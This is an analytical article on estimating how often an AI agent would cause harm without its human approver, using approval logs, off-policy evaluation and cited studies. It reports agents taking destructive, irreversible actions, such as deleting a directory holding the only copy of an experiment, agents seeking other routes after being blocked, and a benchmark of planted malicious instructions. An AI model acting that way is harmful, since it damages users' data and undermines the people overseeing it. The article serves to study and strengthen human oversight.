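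The logs can sometimes show that the comparison is invalid. Suppose another approver in the company let 95 percent of the proposals she reviewed run, and 3 percent of those did harm. Her log would imply an error rate of at least 3 percent, while the lenient approver's implies at most 2.2 percent. If the samples are large enough to rule out chance, either the two received different kinds of proposal or one of them affected outcomes in some other way. But overlapping ranges don't prove that the assignment was random.

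### Strictness and skill

Extrapolation also depends on how skill varies among approvers. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, in which the misconduct rate among the people a judge releases is:

μ + ½λ(κ − 1)

Here μ is the average risk of all defendants, κ is the share the judge releases, and λ measures how well the judge tells risky defendants from safe ones. At κ = 1 the second term disappears, because skill makes no difference when a judge releases everyone. A straight line extended to κ = 1 therefore gives μ if strict and lenient judges are equally skilled on average. If skill rises or falls steadily with leniency, the analyst needs a quadratic curve instead.

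Individual differences in skill can average out among 268 judges, but not between two approvers. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's proposals are harmful. The strict approver doesn't understand the commands and blocks 8 percent of proposals at random, so the harmful actions she lets through amount to 1.84 percent of her proposals. The lenient approver lets 99 percent run but chooses well which to block, so the harmful actions she lets through amount to only 1.2 percent. A line through these two results, plotted against approval rate, slopes downwards and reaches 1.1 percent at full approval, which is less than the harm the lenient approver has already seen. The lenient approver's bounds of 1.2 to 2.2 percent still contain the true rate, because they don't depend on anyone's skill.

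An AI reviewer with an adjustable threshold reduces this problem. Raising the threshold lets more actions through without changing how the reviewer ranks them, so the lenient setting allows everything the strict one allows. If the log stores the reviewer's scores, the company doesn't need a strict group. It can run the lenient setting and see how the share of harmful actions rises as scores approach the threshold. The company still has to extrapolate to actions above the threshold, where harm may rise much more steeply.

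A company with one human approver might try something similar by asking her to be strict about some proposals and lenient about others, chosen at random. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this would work. People don't usually change how they decide from case to case, so an experiment that randomises only the cases can be misleading. Giving each instruction for a week at a time might work better, but a thousand decisions in one week would not be a thousand independent tests of the instruction.

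### Approvers change what the agent proposes

A bail judge makes one decision about a defendant and has few other ways to influence what happens next. Arnold and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that judges affect misconduct only through the release decision, though they say nobody can test this. An approver, by contrast, may work with an agent for hours. If she refuses a deletion and explains why, the agent may suggest archiving the files instead, or look for another way to delete them. After a few refusals, strict and lenient approvers are no longer reviewing the same kinds of proposal, even if sessions were assigned to them at random.

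Assigning each proposal separately solves part of this problem. Each proposal is then equally likely to go to either approver, so both logs are drawn from the same population of actions, though that population still includes only actions proposed under supervision.

Backups also distort the comparison if only some approvers make them before risky commands. The company would need to either make backups routine for everyone, including the agent when it works alone, or record which actions followed a backup and analyse those separately.

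### Users who turn approval off and approvers who get tired

Users who switch approval off may be a poor substitute for the supremely lenient judge. Their agents run everything they propose, but these users chose to do without approval, perhaps because their work was safe. Suppose 0.2 percent of an agent's actions are harmful in disposable test projects and 2 percent are harmful on live servers. If users without approval do 90 percent of their work in test projects, 0.38 percent of their agents' actions will be harmful. In a company that divides its work equally between the two, the rate would be 1.1 percent.

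Comparing users who work on the same type of project would help, unless they also differ in ways the log doesn't record. For example, an experienced user may give clearer instructions, or turn approval off only after watching the agent do the same job many times. Users who aren't watching may also fail to notice harm, which would make working without approval look safer than it is.

Fatigue may make an approver more lenient as a session goes on, but comparing that person's early and late decisions is difficult because the agent's actions change too. A coding agent often begins by reading files and running tests, and only later installs the new version or deletes what it no longer needs. Sessions long enough to tire an approver may also involve harder tasks. More harm late in a session could therefore reflect riskier proposals as well as weaker checking.

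A shared queue could separate the two if it sent early and late actions from many sessions to approvers at random points in their shifts. Tired and alert approvers would then receive the same mix of proposals. Extrapolation would still be unreliable, because fatigue reduces skill as well as strictness. Suppose 2 percent of proposals are harmful. Alert approvers let 92 percent of proposals run, and the harmful ones they let through make up 0.3 percent of all proposals. Tired approvers let a random 99 percent run, so the harmful ones they let through make up 1.98 percent. Extending a straight line through these two results to 100 percent approval gives an estimated harm rate of 2.2 percent, which is above the true rate of 2 percent. In the earlier example, where the lenient approver was more skilled, the estimate was too low.

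## Can off-policy evaluation recover the missing outcomes?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how one way of acting would perform, using data from a different way of acting. Streaming services and online shops use it to assess a new recommendation system before any customer sees it. It can estimate the outcomes missing from an approval log only for kinds of action that approvers sometimes allow, and only if the log records whatever led them to allow some and block others.

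In off-policy evaluation, a policy is any rule for choosing actions, including a partly random one. The logging policy produced the data, and the target policy is the one the analyst wants to evaluate. For an approval log, the logging policy is the agent and the approver together, and the target policy is the agent alone.

### Three estimators

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares three ways of making the estimate when each decision is independent of the others. In the formulas below, n is the number of proposals and X is everything the log records about one of them. E is 1 if the action ran as proposed and 0 if the approver stopped or changed it. Y is 1 if the action did harm.

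Inverse propensity weighting gives an executed action more weight the less likely it was to run. The weight is the action's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Both probabilities include the agent's chance of proposing the action, which cancels out. That leaves 1/p(X), where p(X) is the chance that approvers let a proposal with details X run unchanged:

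r = (1/n) × Σ E·Y / p(X)

Because of this cancellation, an analyst with an approval log needs only the approver's probabilities, as long as the company plans to deploy the same agent that produced the log. A company that evaluates a new language model from an old model's logs has to compare how likely each model was to write a given response. *OTROPE* (2026) reports that for long responses these likelihoods can become extremely small and their ratios unstable. It proposes matching scored responses from the old model with unscored ones from the new model instead.

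The direct method uses an outcome model, g(X), which predicts the chance of harm from a proposal's recorded details. The analyst trains it on the actions that ran, applies it to every proposal and averages the predictions:

r = (1/n) × Σ g(X)

The doubly robust estimator starts with the same predictions. Wherever an outcome is known, it adds the model's error, weighted as in inverse propensity weighting:

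r = (1/n) × Σ [ g(X) + E·(Y − g(X)) / p(X) ]

The earlier example of 800 small refunds and 200 large ones shows what each estimator needs. Adjusting for refund size gave an estimated unsupervised error rate of 2.8 percent. If the analyst instead leaves size out of the outcome model, it predicts the approved-action error rate of 2.1 percent for every refund. Leaving size out of the approval probabilities sets them all to the overall approval rate of 80 percent.

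| What the analyst gets wrong | Inverse propensity weighting | Direct method | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| The outcome model | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| The approval probabilities | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Both | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Inverse propensity weighting needs accurate approval probabilities, and the direct method needs an accurate outcome model. The doubly robust estimator needs only one of the two to be accurate, which is how it got its name.

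Inverse propensity weighting can also be very noisy. If approvers allow only 1 in 100 proposals of some kind, each approved proposal that causes harm counts as 100 harmful ones. Dudík and colleagues tested all three estimators on nine public classification datasets, revealing only one randomly chosen result for each example. Inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator were right on average, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method's estimates were often far from the true value because its simple linear model fitted the data badly.

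A good outcome model can reverse that order. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) compared the estimators on simulated office tasks, such as closing support tickets, where software had to choose among eleven tools. A successful task earned one point, minus costs and a penalty for unsafe results. In a test with linear models, the direct method missed the true average score by 0.014 points and the doubly robust estimator by 0.027. When the environment had changed since the outcome model was trained, the direct method missed by 0.095 and the doubly robust estimator by 0.023, because the doubly robust estimator could use fresh outcomes to correct the outdated model.

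### What happens when approvers always block

All of these results require support, meaning that every action the target policy would take must have had some chance of running under the logging policy. If approvers always block a kind of action, p(X) and E are both zero, so the weighted term is zero divided by zero. In practice, software usually adds up only the actions that ran, which has the same effect as counting the others as harmless.

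*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that inverse propensity weighting misses exactly the average outcome of unsupported actions, which the logging policy never takes. In an approval log, these are the actions that approvers always block, so the estimate is too low by the harm those actions would have done. Suppose the approvers in the ledger of 10,000 proposals follow fixed rules and would make the same 400 interventions again. Every approved action then has a weight of 1, and the estimate is 48 in 10,000, or 0.48 percent, which is the lower worst-case bound.

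The error can also make a bad agent look like a good one. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, scores run from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. Actions that never appear in the log count as 0, the best possible score. If they make up at least 60 percent of the bad policy's actions, its estimated score can match the good policy's, however much data there is.

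The direct method estimates outcomes for such actions, but only by extrapolating from actions that approvers allowed. If the recorded details of the ledger's 400 stopped or changed actions look like those of the approved ones, the model will predict that about 2 of the 400 are harmful, the same share as among the approved actions.

The doubly robust estimator has the same problem. Dudík and colleagues show that its average error is the average of Δ × δ, where Δ is the outcome model's error and δ = 1 − p/p̂ measures how far the estimated approval probability p̂ is from the true one, p. For an action that approvers always block, p is zero, so δ is 1 for any positive p̂, and the outcome model's full error remains. The correction term can't reduce this error because it applies only to actions that ran.

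Support can also appear to hold when it doesn't. In the earlier example of two identical-looking $90 refunds, a phone call led the approver to block the harmful one and allow the other. Judging by the log, the approval probability seems to be 50 percent, so the harmless refund gets a weight of 2 and the estimated error rate is zero. But the harmful refund never had a 50 percent chance of approval. In Li's experiments, software chose each action at random and recorded the probability it had used. A human approver doesn't choose at random, so the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the recorded details and hope that nothing else affected the decision.

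Sachdeva and colleagues consider three responses to missing support. The first is to forbid the target policy from taking any action that the logging policy never took. A company could do this by permanently filtering out the kinds of action its approvers always block, and evaluating the agent and filter together. The second is to extrapolate, with the risks already described. The third is to choose only among policies that rarely take unlogged actions, which worked particularly well in their experiments. This can help a company pick an agent, but it doesn't measure the error rate of the agent the company already has.

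### More detail means less support

An analyst can reduce the problem of unrecorded information by recording more about each proposal, but the more detailed a description is, the fewer past cases match it.

In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) measured this effect in a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, from creating an order to paying the invoice. They first described each situation only by the latest activity, such as recording an invoice, which gave 42 possible situations. They then added the type of item, whether the invoice had to be checked against a goods receipt, the amount of money involved and whether a person or a computer system had acted, which gave 668.

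They also counted how often each next step had followed each situation, and how many of the recorded steps belonged to rare combinations.

| Description of the situation | Situations | Combinations of situation and next step | Steps in combinations seen fewer than 200 times | Steps in combinations seen fewer than 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest activity only | 42 | 498 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
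| With item type and receipt rule | 190 | 1,217 | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| With amount and type of actor as well | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

Looking only at how common each situation was would have hidden much of the problem, because an agent has to choose a step, and a common situation can include steps that people rarely take. Even with the fullest description, only 4.6 percent of the records came from situations seen fewer than 1,000 times.

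If 1 in 10,000 actions of some kind is harmful, a thousand examples will probably include no harmful ones. The procurement log also has an advantage over an approval log, because every combination in the table happened at least once. Pal and Bhattacharya note that an agent's situation would normally include other information beyond their five variables, such as retrieved documents and earlier conversation, which would usually make support even thinner.

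They also built a simple simulated agent from the first 80 percent of cases and tested it on the rest. In each situation, it took the most common next step but handed the decision to a person if the past cases were too few, too varied or too valuable. At a medium level of caution, the steps it took on its own matched the recorded next step 63.7 percent of the time.

That figure measures agreement with the record, which doesn't show whether the recorded step was a good one. If a clerk paid an invoice that should have been queried, the test marks the simulated agent right for paying it and wrong for querying it. A different step might also have worked equally well. Some of the recorded events, such as a supplier issuing a debit memo, weren't the company's decisions. Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that their test measures imitation and can't replace evaluating a deployed system.

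The same reasoning applies to an approver's rewrites. If an agent proposes a $90 refund and the approver changes it to $85, an analyst who treats the approver's version as correct will record an error, though the customer may have been owed $90. Like the block rate, this comparison measures how often the agent and the approver differ.

### Substitutes for random approval

Several papers from 2026 try to evaluate policies when the logging policy chose actions with little or no randomness. They rely on another source of information about the missing outcomes, and that source is usually absent when an approver vetoes an action.

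*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) studies websites that always show the same ranked list to the same kind of user. In its example, three items can appear in six orders, but the site only ever shows one. A new policy would show that order 10 percent of the time, so that order's weight is 0.1, and the weights for the other five orders are undefined.

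Their solution is to weight clicks instead of lists. Users sometimes click on an item near the bottom, so the log contains some information about how that item would do at the top. In the example, a user has a 20 percent chance of clicking the third item under the old policy and a 48 percent chance under the new one, so each click on it gets a weight of 48/20, or 2.4. This gives the right answer on average if every item users might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one, and if what happens after a click doesn't depend on the rest of the list.

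The method had much smaller errors than the standard ones in simulations. It also did better on data from the video app Kuaishou, where Tanaka and colleagues made both the old and the new policy deterministic. Some bias remained there because certain items had no chance of a click under the old policy. A blocked action always has this problem because it cannot take effect, whereas an item at the bottom of a list is still on the page. Applying the method to approval logs therefore means assuming that approvers never fully block an action.

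Another approach is to simulate what would have happened. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on logged runs to predict how the environment responds to an agent's actions. At each step of the simulation, the agent being evaluated chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation, and another part of the system predicts the reward.

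They tested this on four benchmarks, including online shopping and household tasks in a text-based world. They made weaker versions of each agent they evaluated by replacing 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its actions with random ones, then compared the simulated ranking of these versions with their ranking in the real benchmark. The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, compared with 0.48 for the best of five older methods. Methods based on weighting did poorly because the likelihood ratios for whole runs spanned up to thirty orders of magnitude.

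Most of those correlations come from only five versions of an agent, so they are imprecise. In one configuration the correlation was 0.67, with a 95 percent interval from −0.91 to 1. The simulation might also correctly rank one agent as safer than another but badly misestimate how often each does harm.

A greater difficulty for approval logs is that the world model learned from agents that acted without an approver, so its training data included the consequences of their mistakes. A world model trained on an approval log would have to predict the effects of deleting a production database from runs in which nobody deleted one. It would be a more elaborate outcome model with the same need to extrapolate. Liu, Xiong and colleagues say their experiments do not cover actions entirely outside the logged data.

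Li instead asks when the missing outcomes don't matter. In one set of experiments, the logging software never used three of the eleven tools. For policies that relied on those tools, Li's evaluation software reported the score as "not identified" instead of filling it in with a prediction. But the difference between two policies' scores may still be identifiable. If both policies would take the same unlogged action in the same situation, its unknown outcome affects both scores equally and cancels out.

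Where the policies disagree, the width of the possible range for the difference in their average scores is:

W = (highest score − lowest score) × average of Σ |π₁(a) − π₂(a)|

The sum covers only actions that the logging policy never took, and π₁(a) and π₂(a) are the two policies' probabilities of taking action a.

This could help a company compare two versions of an agent. If both versions would propose the same forbidden deletion, the comparison doesn't depend on what the deletion would have done. It doesn't help the company decide whether to remove the approver, because the agent alone would run every blocked action and the supervised agent would run none of them, so the unknown outcomes of those actions don't cancel. If harm scores 1 and no harm scores 0, W is the share of proposals that approvers always block.

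Li also tried the idea on 1,930 public tasks in which software has to pick the right function to call, or none. Li excluded a quarter of the functions from the log, and one policy copied an existing system wherever a comparison would otherwise have depended on an excluded function. The difference between this policy and the existing system was identifiable in all five runs, although neither policy's own score was. But the test sets contained only 57 to 132 tasks each, and sampling error was too large to certify an improvement in any of the 15 runs on the public tasks, including those with nothing excluded.

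### Letting a few stopped actions run

A company can create support by occasionally overriding its approvers at random. Suppose that after the approvers have made their decisions, software picks 20 of the ledger's 400 stopped or changed actions at random and runs them as the agent proposed. Each of the 20 represents 20 of the 400, so if 10 do harm, an estimated 200 of the 400 would have done harm. Adding the 48 harmful approved actions gives 248 in 10,000, an unsupervised error rate of about 2.5 percent.

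The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 1.6 to 3.4 percent, less than half as wide as the worst-case range of 0.48 to 4.48 percent. It doesn't depend on any assumption about the approvers' skill or honesty. Unrecorded information doesn't matter either, because the software chooses without regard to what the approver knew.

Unlike the worst-case range, this interval narrows as the log grows. With 100,000 proposals, 4,000 interventions and 200 random releases, half of which did harm, it would run from about 2.2 to 2.8 percent. A small number of releases provides less information about rare harm. If none of the 20 released actions had done harm, up to about 14 percent of the 400 could still have been harmful, and the unsupervised error rate could be as high as 1 percent.

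To get this estimate, the company has to let through 10 harmful actions that approvers had already stopped. It can therefore release only actions whose harm would be small and reversible, and it should be ready to compensate anyone affected. It can't reasonably delete a customer's records to improve a statistic. It can back up the data before a release, as long as it still counts any damage as harm before restoring the data.

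The most dangerous actions therefore stay blocked, and only the worst-case bounds apply to them. Suppose 40 of the 400 are too dangerous to release. The company releases 18 of the other 360, and 9 do harm, which implies 180 harmful actions among the 360. Adding the 48 harmful approved actions and between 0 and 40 harmful actions among the dangerous ones gives an unsupervised error rate between 2.3 and 2.7 percent, or roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percent after allowing for sampling error. The 40 blocked actions add little uncertainty to the error rate, but they could account for most of the damage.

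### Choosing which actions to release

Some releases are more informative than others. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows how to choose the logging probabilities to make the estimate as accurate as possible. In one simulation, a streaming service with 10,000 items wanted to evaluate a policy that recommended only the 10 best for each user. Recommending the 10 items rated highest by rough estimates gave as accurate an answer from 1,000 observations as recommending items completely at random gave from 100,000. Random recommendations mostly produced data about items the target policy would never choose.

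The paper also shows that when the target policy always takes the same action in a given situation, the best way to collect data is to run that policy. Once an unsupervised agent has proposed an action, it would always run it, so the most informative log would come from letting the agent work unsupervised. But the company is trying to assess the risk of doing that before taking it. The paper assumes the designer can choose the logging probabilities freely, so its mathematics can help plan releases but can't help the company learn about actions that must stay blocked.

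A company that can release only a limited number of actions could divide the releases among groups by Neyman allocation, a survey-sampling rule that Douglas and colleagues build on. The rule assigns more of the sample to groups that are large or whose outcomes vary a lot. Suppose the company thinks about half of the ledger's 300 rewritten actions would have been harmful as proposed, and so would about 95 percent of the 100 blocked ones. The rule would then assign about 17 of the 20 releases to the rewritten actions. The outcome of a blocked action is already fairly predictable, so releasing one would teach the company less and probably do harm.

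Douglas and colleagues also warn that if a logging policy never takes any of the target policy's actions, the estimate is always zero, with no variation. A narrow confidence interval can therefore mean that the data contain nothing relevant, so an analyst who reports a very precise error rate from an approval log should also report what share of proposals had no chance of running.

### Combining releases with the rest of the log

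The large approval log is still useful once a company has some random releases. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study a similar combination of logged and randomized data for companies that want to know which language model serves their users best. Usage logs are misleading because users choose their own models. Someone who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate it highly, but that rating is weak evidence of how other users would rate it.

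They combine such a log with two other sources. A small experiment assigns models to users at random and records the ratings, and a simulator reruns each model on stored prompts to see what it would have written. They prove that the experiment and the simulator together are enough to determine how well each model would do, so the log can only make the estimate more precise.

In a test with news summaries, the log helped most when the experiment was small. Jin and Syrgkanis measured the average loss in quality from recommending a model that wasn't the best for an article. With 20 randomised ratings and 2,000 log entries, the loss was 0.0170 using the experiment alone and 0.0128 using the best method that drew on the log. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, with a loss of 0.0121 compared with 0.0128 for the best log-based method. The researchers constructed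 both the log and the experiment by resampling real summaries.

For an approval log, random releases serve as the experiment. The simulator is unnecessary because the log is missing the outcomes of the agent's proposals, not the proposals themselves. This design handles unrecorded information but doesn't solve the problem of vetoes, because the experiment must include every kind of output the analyst wants to score. A bad summary is easy to include because a person can rate it without harm to anyone, but a forbidden deletion would have to be run, at least in a copy of the system. The proof also covers only single exchanges, not long interactions in which earlier results influence later ones.

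With the doubly robust formula, an analyst can use the log to get a more precise estimate from a few releases. Suppose the analyst builds a model from past outcomes and approvers' written reasons, and it predicts that 200 of the ledger's 400 stopped or changed actions would have been harmful. Among the 20 random releases, the model is right about 18, with one false alarm and one miss. The two errors cancel, so the estimate is still 248 in 10,000, but the 95 percent interval narrows from 1.6–3.4 percent to about 1.9–3.0 percent. If the model had been poor, its errors would have shown up in the releases and the interval would have been wider. Without any releases, the analyst would have had the same prediction of 200 but could not have checked it.

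## What do the logs miss when a task takes many steps?

The methods described so far estimate how often a single proposed action would be harmful. A manager considering removing the approver usually needs the solo task failure rate, which is the share of whole tasks that would go wrong without the approver. This rate is harder to estimate from an approval log, because each intervention changes the rest of the task.

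If an approver blocks the third action of a task, the agent chooses its fourth in a situation it would not have reached alone. *CowPilot* (2025) describes a browser tool that lets a person take over from a web agent for a few steps and then hand back control. The agent continues from where the person stopped. An approval log would show the agent's next step as its own work, approved unchanged, even though the person's steps had led to it.

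Such steps can make up much of a log. Suppose the ledger's 10,000 proposals came from 500 tasks of 20 actions each, and reviewers intervened on a random 4 percent of the proposals. The agent would then take an average of about 13 actions per task before the first intervention, and about 2,900 of the 9,600 approved actions would come after one.

### From harmful actions to failed tasks

The simplest calculation assumes that every action has the same chance of harm, r, whatever happened earlier in the task. The share of n-action tasks with at least one harmful action is then:

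1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Harmful share of actions | Where the figure comes from | 20-action tasks with a harmful action | Task length at which half contain one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | The ledger's approved-action error rate | 9.5% | About 138 actions |
| 2.48% | Half of the 400 interventions prevented harm | 39% | About 28 actions |
| 4.48% | All 400 interventions prevented harm | 60% | About 15 actions |

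With an error rate of 0.5 percent per action, almost one in ten 20-action tasks includes a harmful action. With an intervention rate of 4 percent per action, only 44 percent of these tasks (0.96²⁰) would run without any intervention.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the formula to an agent with a gate. If a share q of proposals is harmful and the gate misses a share β of those, the harmful share of tasks is 1 − (1 − qβ)ⁿ. In the earlier example where the ledger's approvers detect 60 percent of harmful actions, 1.2 percent of proposals are harmful. About 9 percent of tasks would then do harm with the approvers in place, and about 21 percent without them. Ray warns that the formula does not apply if blocking an action changes what the agent proposes later.

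The last column of the table uses the formula ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r), from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). They state that it assumes the chance of an error is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. Neither assumption holds in their experiments.

The assumption of independence can change the answer a great deal. If 248 of the 10,000 proposals are harmful, they could all belong to 13 of the 500 tasks, or each could belong to a different task. The share of tasks with a harmful action could therefore be anywhere from 2.6 to 49.6 percent, compared with the formula's estimate of 39 percent.

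### Errors cluster, and agents repair some of them

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. In the software and computer-use runs, every step was labelled correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software repair and 5.3 percent in computer use. After a wrong step, those figures rose to 40.4 and 58.1 percent.

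In a 20-step software task with these rates, about 4.6 percent of all steps would be wrong. An analyst who treated the errors as independent would conclude that 61 percent of tasks contain a wrong step, but the correct figure is 46 percent, because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks.

Supervision hides how wrong steps cluster within a task. If an approver stopped every wrong step and put the agent back on course, only 3.0 percent of the proposals in her log would be wrong. In computer use, the figure would be 5.3 percent, half the 10.6 percent that the agent would get wrong alone. She could still work out correctly how many tasks contain at least one wrong step, but she would underestimate how many more would follow without supervision, and each of those could do further damage.

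These calculations assume that one wrong step causes the next. Some of the clustering probably occurs because difficult tasks and weak agents produce many errors, whether or not one leads to another. In that case, an approver who corrects one error does less to prevent the next.

Agents also repair their own mistakes, which makes the formula too pessimistic. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs. Agents fixed 54.8 percent of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8 percent in web tasks without help, typically within two or three steps. An approver who steps in immediately will therefore block some errors that the agent would have fixed, and the log can't show which ones. She may also deprive the agent of useful experience. Agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76 percent of later errors of the same type in the same task.

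An agent can fix its errors and still fail the task. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60 percent of the tasks in which they fixed every error, compared with about 21 percent of those in which they fixed none. Rahman and colleagues found that agents recovered in 30.5 percent of runs with a mistake, counting a recovery only if the agent went on to solve the task. The rate was 72 percent in software engineering and 19 percent in computer use. They attribute the difference to feedback, since a coding agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing one that the repair worked.

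An approver can supply feedback that the agent would otherwise miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72 percent of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. A person reading the same record might act on it, and the log would then include successful tasks that the agent alone would have failed.

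An agent can also do harm while completing a task. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, including some in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. Three quarters of the 65 were irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the job. An organisation therefore has to decide whether "going wrong" means failing to do the work, doing damage, or either. In the calculations here, it means doing damage.

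### How an intervention changes later proposals

Approvers block an agent's mistakes, so the log contains little evidence of how the agent behaves in the situations those mistakes would lead to. A similar problem occurs in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from records of the expert's work. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that the learner's actions influence the situations it meets next. One mistake may take it into a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another. They show that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

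Suppose an agent that has made no mistakes so far has a 0.5 percent chance of making one at each of 20 steps. If its errors were independent, it would make an average of 0.1 wrong moves per task. In the worst case, every move after the first mistake is also wrong, so that mistake leads to between 1 and 20 wrong moves in total, depending on when it happens, and the average rises to about 1 per task. Doubling the length of the task would roughly double the independent-error average and almost quadruple the worst-case average.

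Real agents do drift in this way, though they should not be expected to drift as far as in the worst case. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that language-model agents' runs diverged further from those of the experts they had learned from as a run went on. The later actions in a supervised task are therefore likely to be the least informative about how the agent would act alone.

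The standard remedy in imitation learning is DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches. According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), the error then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of the square of its length. An approver who blocks mistakes can't provide this data, because the agent never reaches the situations that follow them.

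Rewrites can also prevent later errors, because the corrected action may stay in the agent's context, the text it reads before choosing its next step. Suppose an agent has ten refunds to process from a file that lists amounts in cents. It misreads them as dollars and proposes $9,000 for the first refund instead of $90. The approver corrects it, the agent follows the corrected example for the other nine, and she approves those unchanged. The log shows one bad proposal in ten, but the agent would have got all ten wrong without the correction.

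Experiments with edited histories suggest that this can happen. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns and altered the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The effect disappeared in models that reason at length before answering, as most current agents do. Those models seemed to work out each turn without looking back at their old answers. In the refund example, though, even a careful reasoner would learn from the correction that the file is in cents.

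In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model without extended reasoning number each record it processed, and added 10 to one of its earlier counts. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count came before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps, again in all 20 runs. Serval did not establish whether one reminder would have been enough, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect of an altered history persists than that a single rewrite will permanently fix an agent's mistake.

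A refusal changes the agent's context too, and may prompt it to try another route. Ray ran an agent with and without an automated gate on 389 tasks from a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material the agent reads. With a strict gate, the attack succeeded in 5 tasks where it had failed without the gate, and failed in 34 where it had succeeded. With a more lenient gate, the numbers were 22 and 29. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, but Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the agent's response to being blocked. If so, removing an approver could prevent some harm as well as allow more.

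The quality of supervision also affects how good the agent appears. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports a small user study in which the developers of a web assistant added a module that predicts when the user will want to step in, but left the agent that carries out the steps unchanged. Users' ratings rose by an average of 36.8 percent.

### Why supervised runs can't settle the question

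Ray proves that data gathered without a gate is not always enough to determine how an agent would perform with one. The proof compares two agents that each propose two actions. The first action is harmful with probability q, and the gate cannot detect when it is. If the first action runs, both agents always follow it with a harmless one. If the gate blocks it, Agent 1 still proposes a harmless action next, but Agent 2 proposes a harmful one with probability p.

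Without a gate, the two agents produce identical records. To prevent all harm, a gate must block every opening action, and for Agent 2 it must also block every second action. On average, it blocks 1 − q harmless actions per task for Agent 1 and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for Agent 2. No analysis of the ungated records, however many there are, can determine which average applies.

An organisation with an approval log has to reason in the opposite direction, and a similar example shows that this fails too. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 database clean-up jobs. In 100 of its jobs, each agent first proposes switching its connection from the test database to the live one, which does no harm by itself. Approvers always block the switch, and the agent then clears the test database as intended. If they had approved it, Agent 1 would have noticed the live data and switched back, while Agent 2 would have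 deleted the data.

The agents have identical approval logs. Both also have an unsupervised error rate of zero, because every action they proposed under supervision would have been harmless on its own. But the solo task failure rate is zero for Agent 1 and 10 percent for Agent 2. Even recovering the outcome of every blocked action would not reveal this difference, because Agent 2 never proposed the fatal deletion under supervision.

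Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, prove a related result about workflows in which several AI components handle a task in turn. For example, one component might plan the work, two might attempt it, one might check the answers and one might write the summary. The researchers wanted to save money by skipping components, so they asked whether logs of the full workflow could show that a skip was safe, meaning the result would be at least as good without that component.

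The proof uses two hypothetical worlds with exactly the same logs. Skipping the component never changes the result in one world, but in the other it worsens the result for some of the tasks that went well. The logs can't be used to tell the worlds apart because the component ran every time. The proof requires only that the full workflow sometimes scores above zero in the logs, since otherwise skipping a component could not lower the score.

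The proof also applies when the component is an approver. A company might have a year of logs with no failed tasks, and those logs would be consistent both with an agent that never needed supervision and with one that would have failed every week without it.

According to Xu and colleagues, a company can solve this problem either by recording what happens when it actually skips the component or by making an assumption that links the results with and without it. For approvers, a reasonable assumption is that if the approver let every action in a task run unchanged, the agent would have done the same things without her. This requires that she did nothing else that mattered, such as making a backup, and that the agent did not behave differently because it was supervised. In tasks where she did intervene, the same assumption covers the steps before her first intervention.

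It is enough to bound the solo task failure rate. The next table divides the ledger's 500 tasks by what happened first, again assuming that harm and interventions fell on actions at random. A company with a real log could count the tasks in each group instead of making this assumption.

| What the log shows | Tasks | If the agent had worked alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention and no harm | 200 | No harm |
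| No intervention, some harm | 21 | The same harm |
| Harm, then an intervention | 11 | The same initial harm |
| An intervention before any harm | 268 | Unknown |

Between 32 and 300 of the 500 tasks (6.4 to 60 percent) would have included a harmful action. The range for single actions was only 4 percentage points wide. The lower bound is below the 9.5 percent from the simple formula because some of the harmful actions in the log came after an intervention, and the agent might never have taken them without it.

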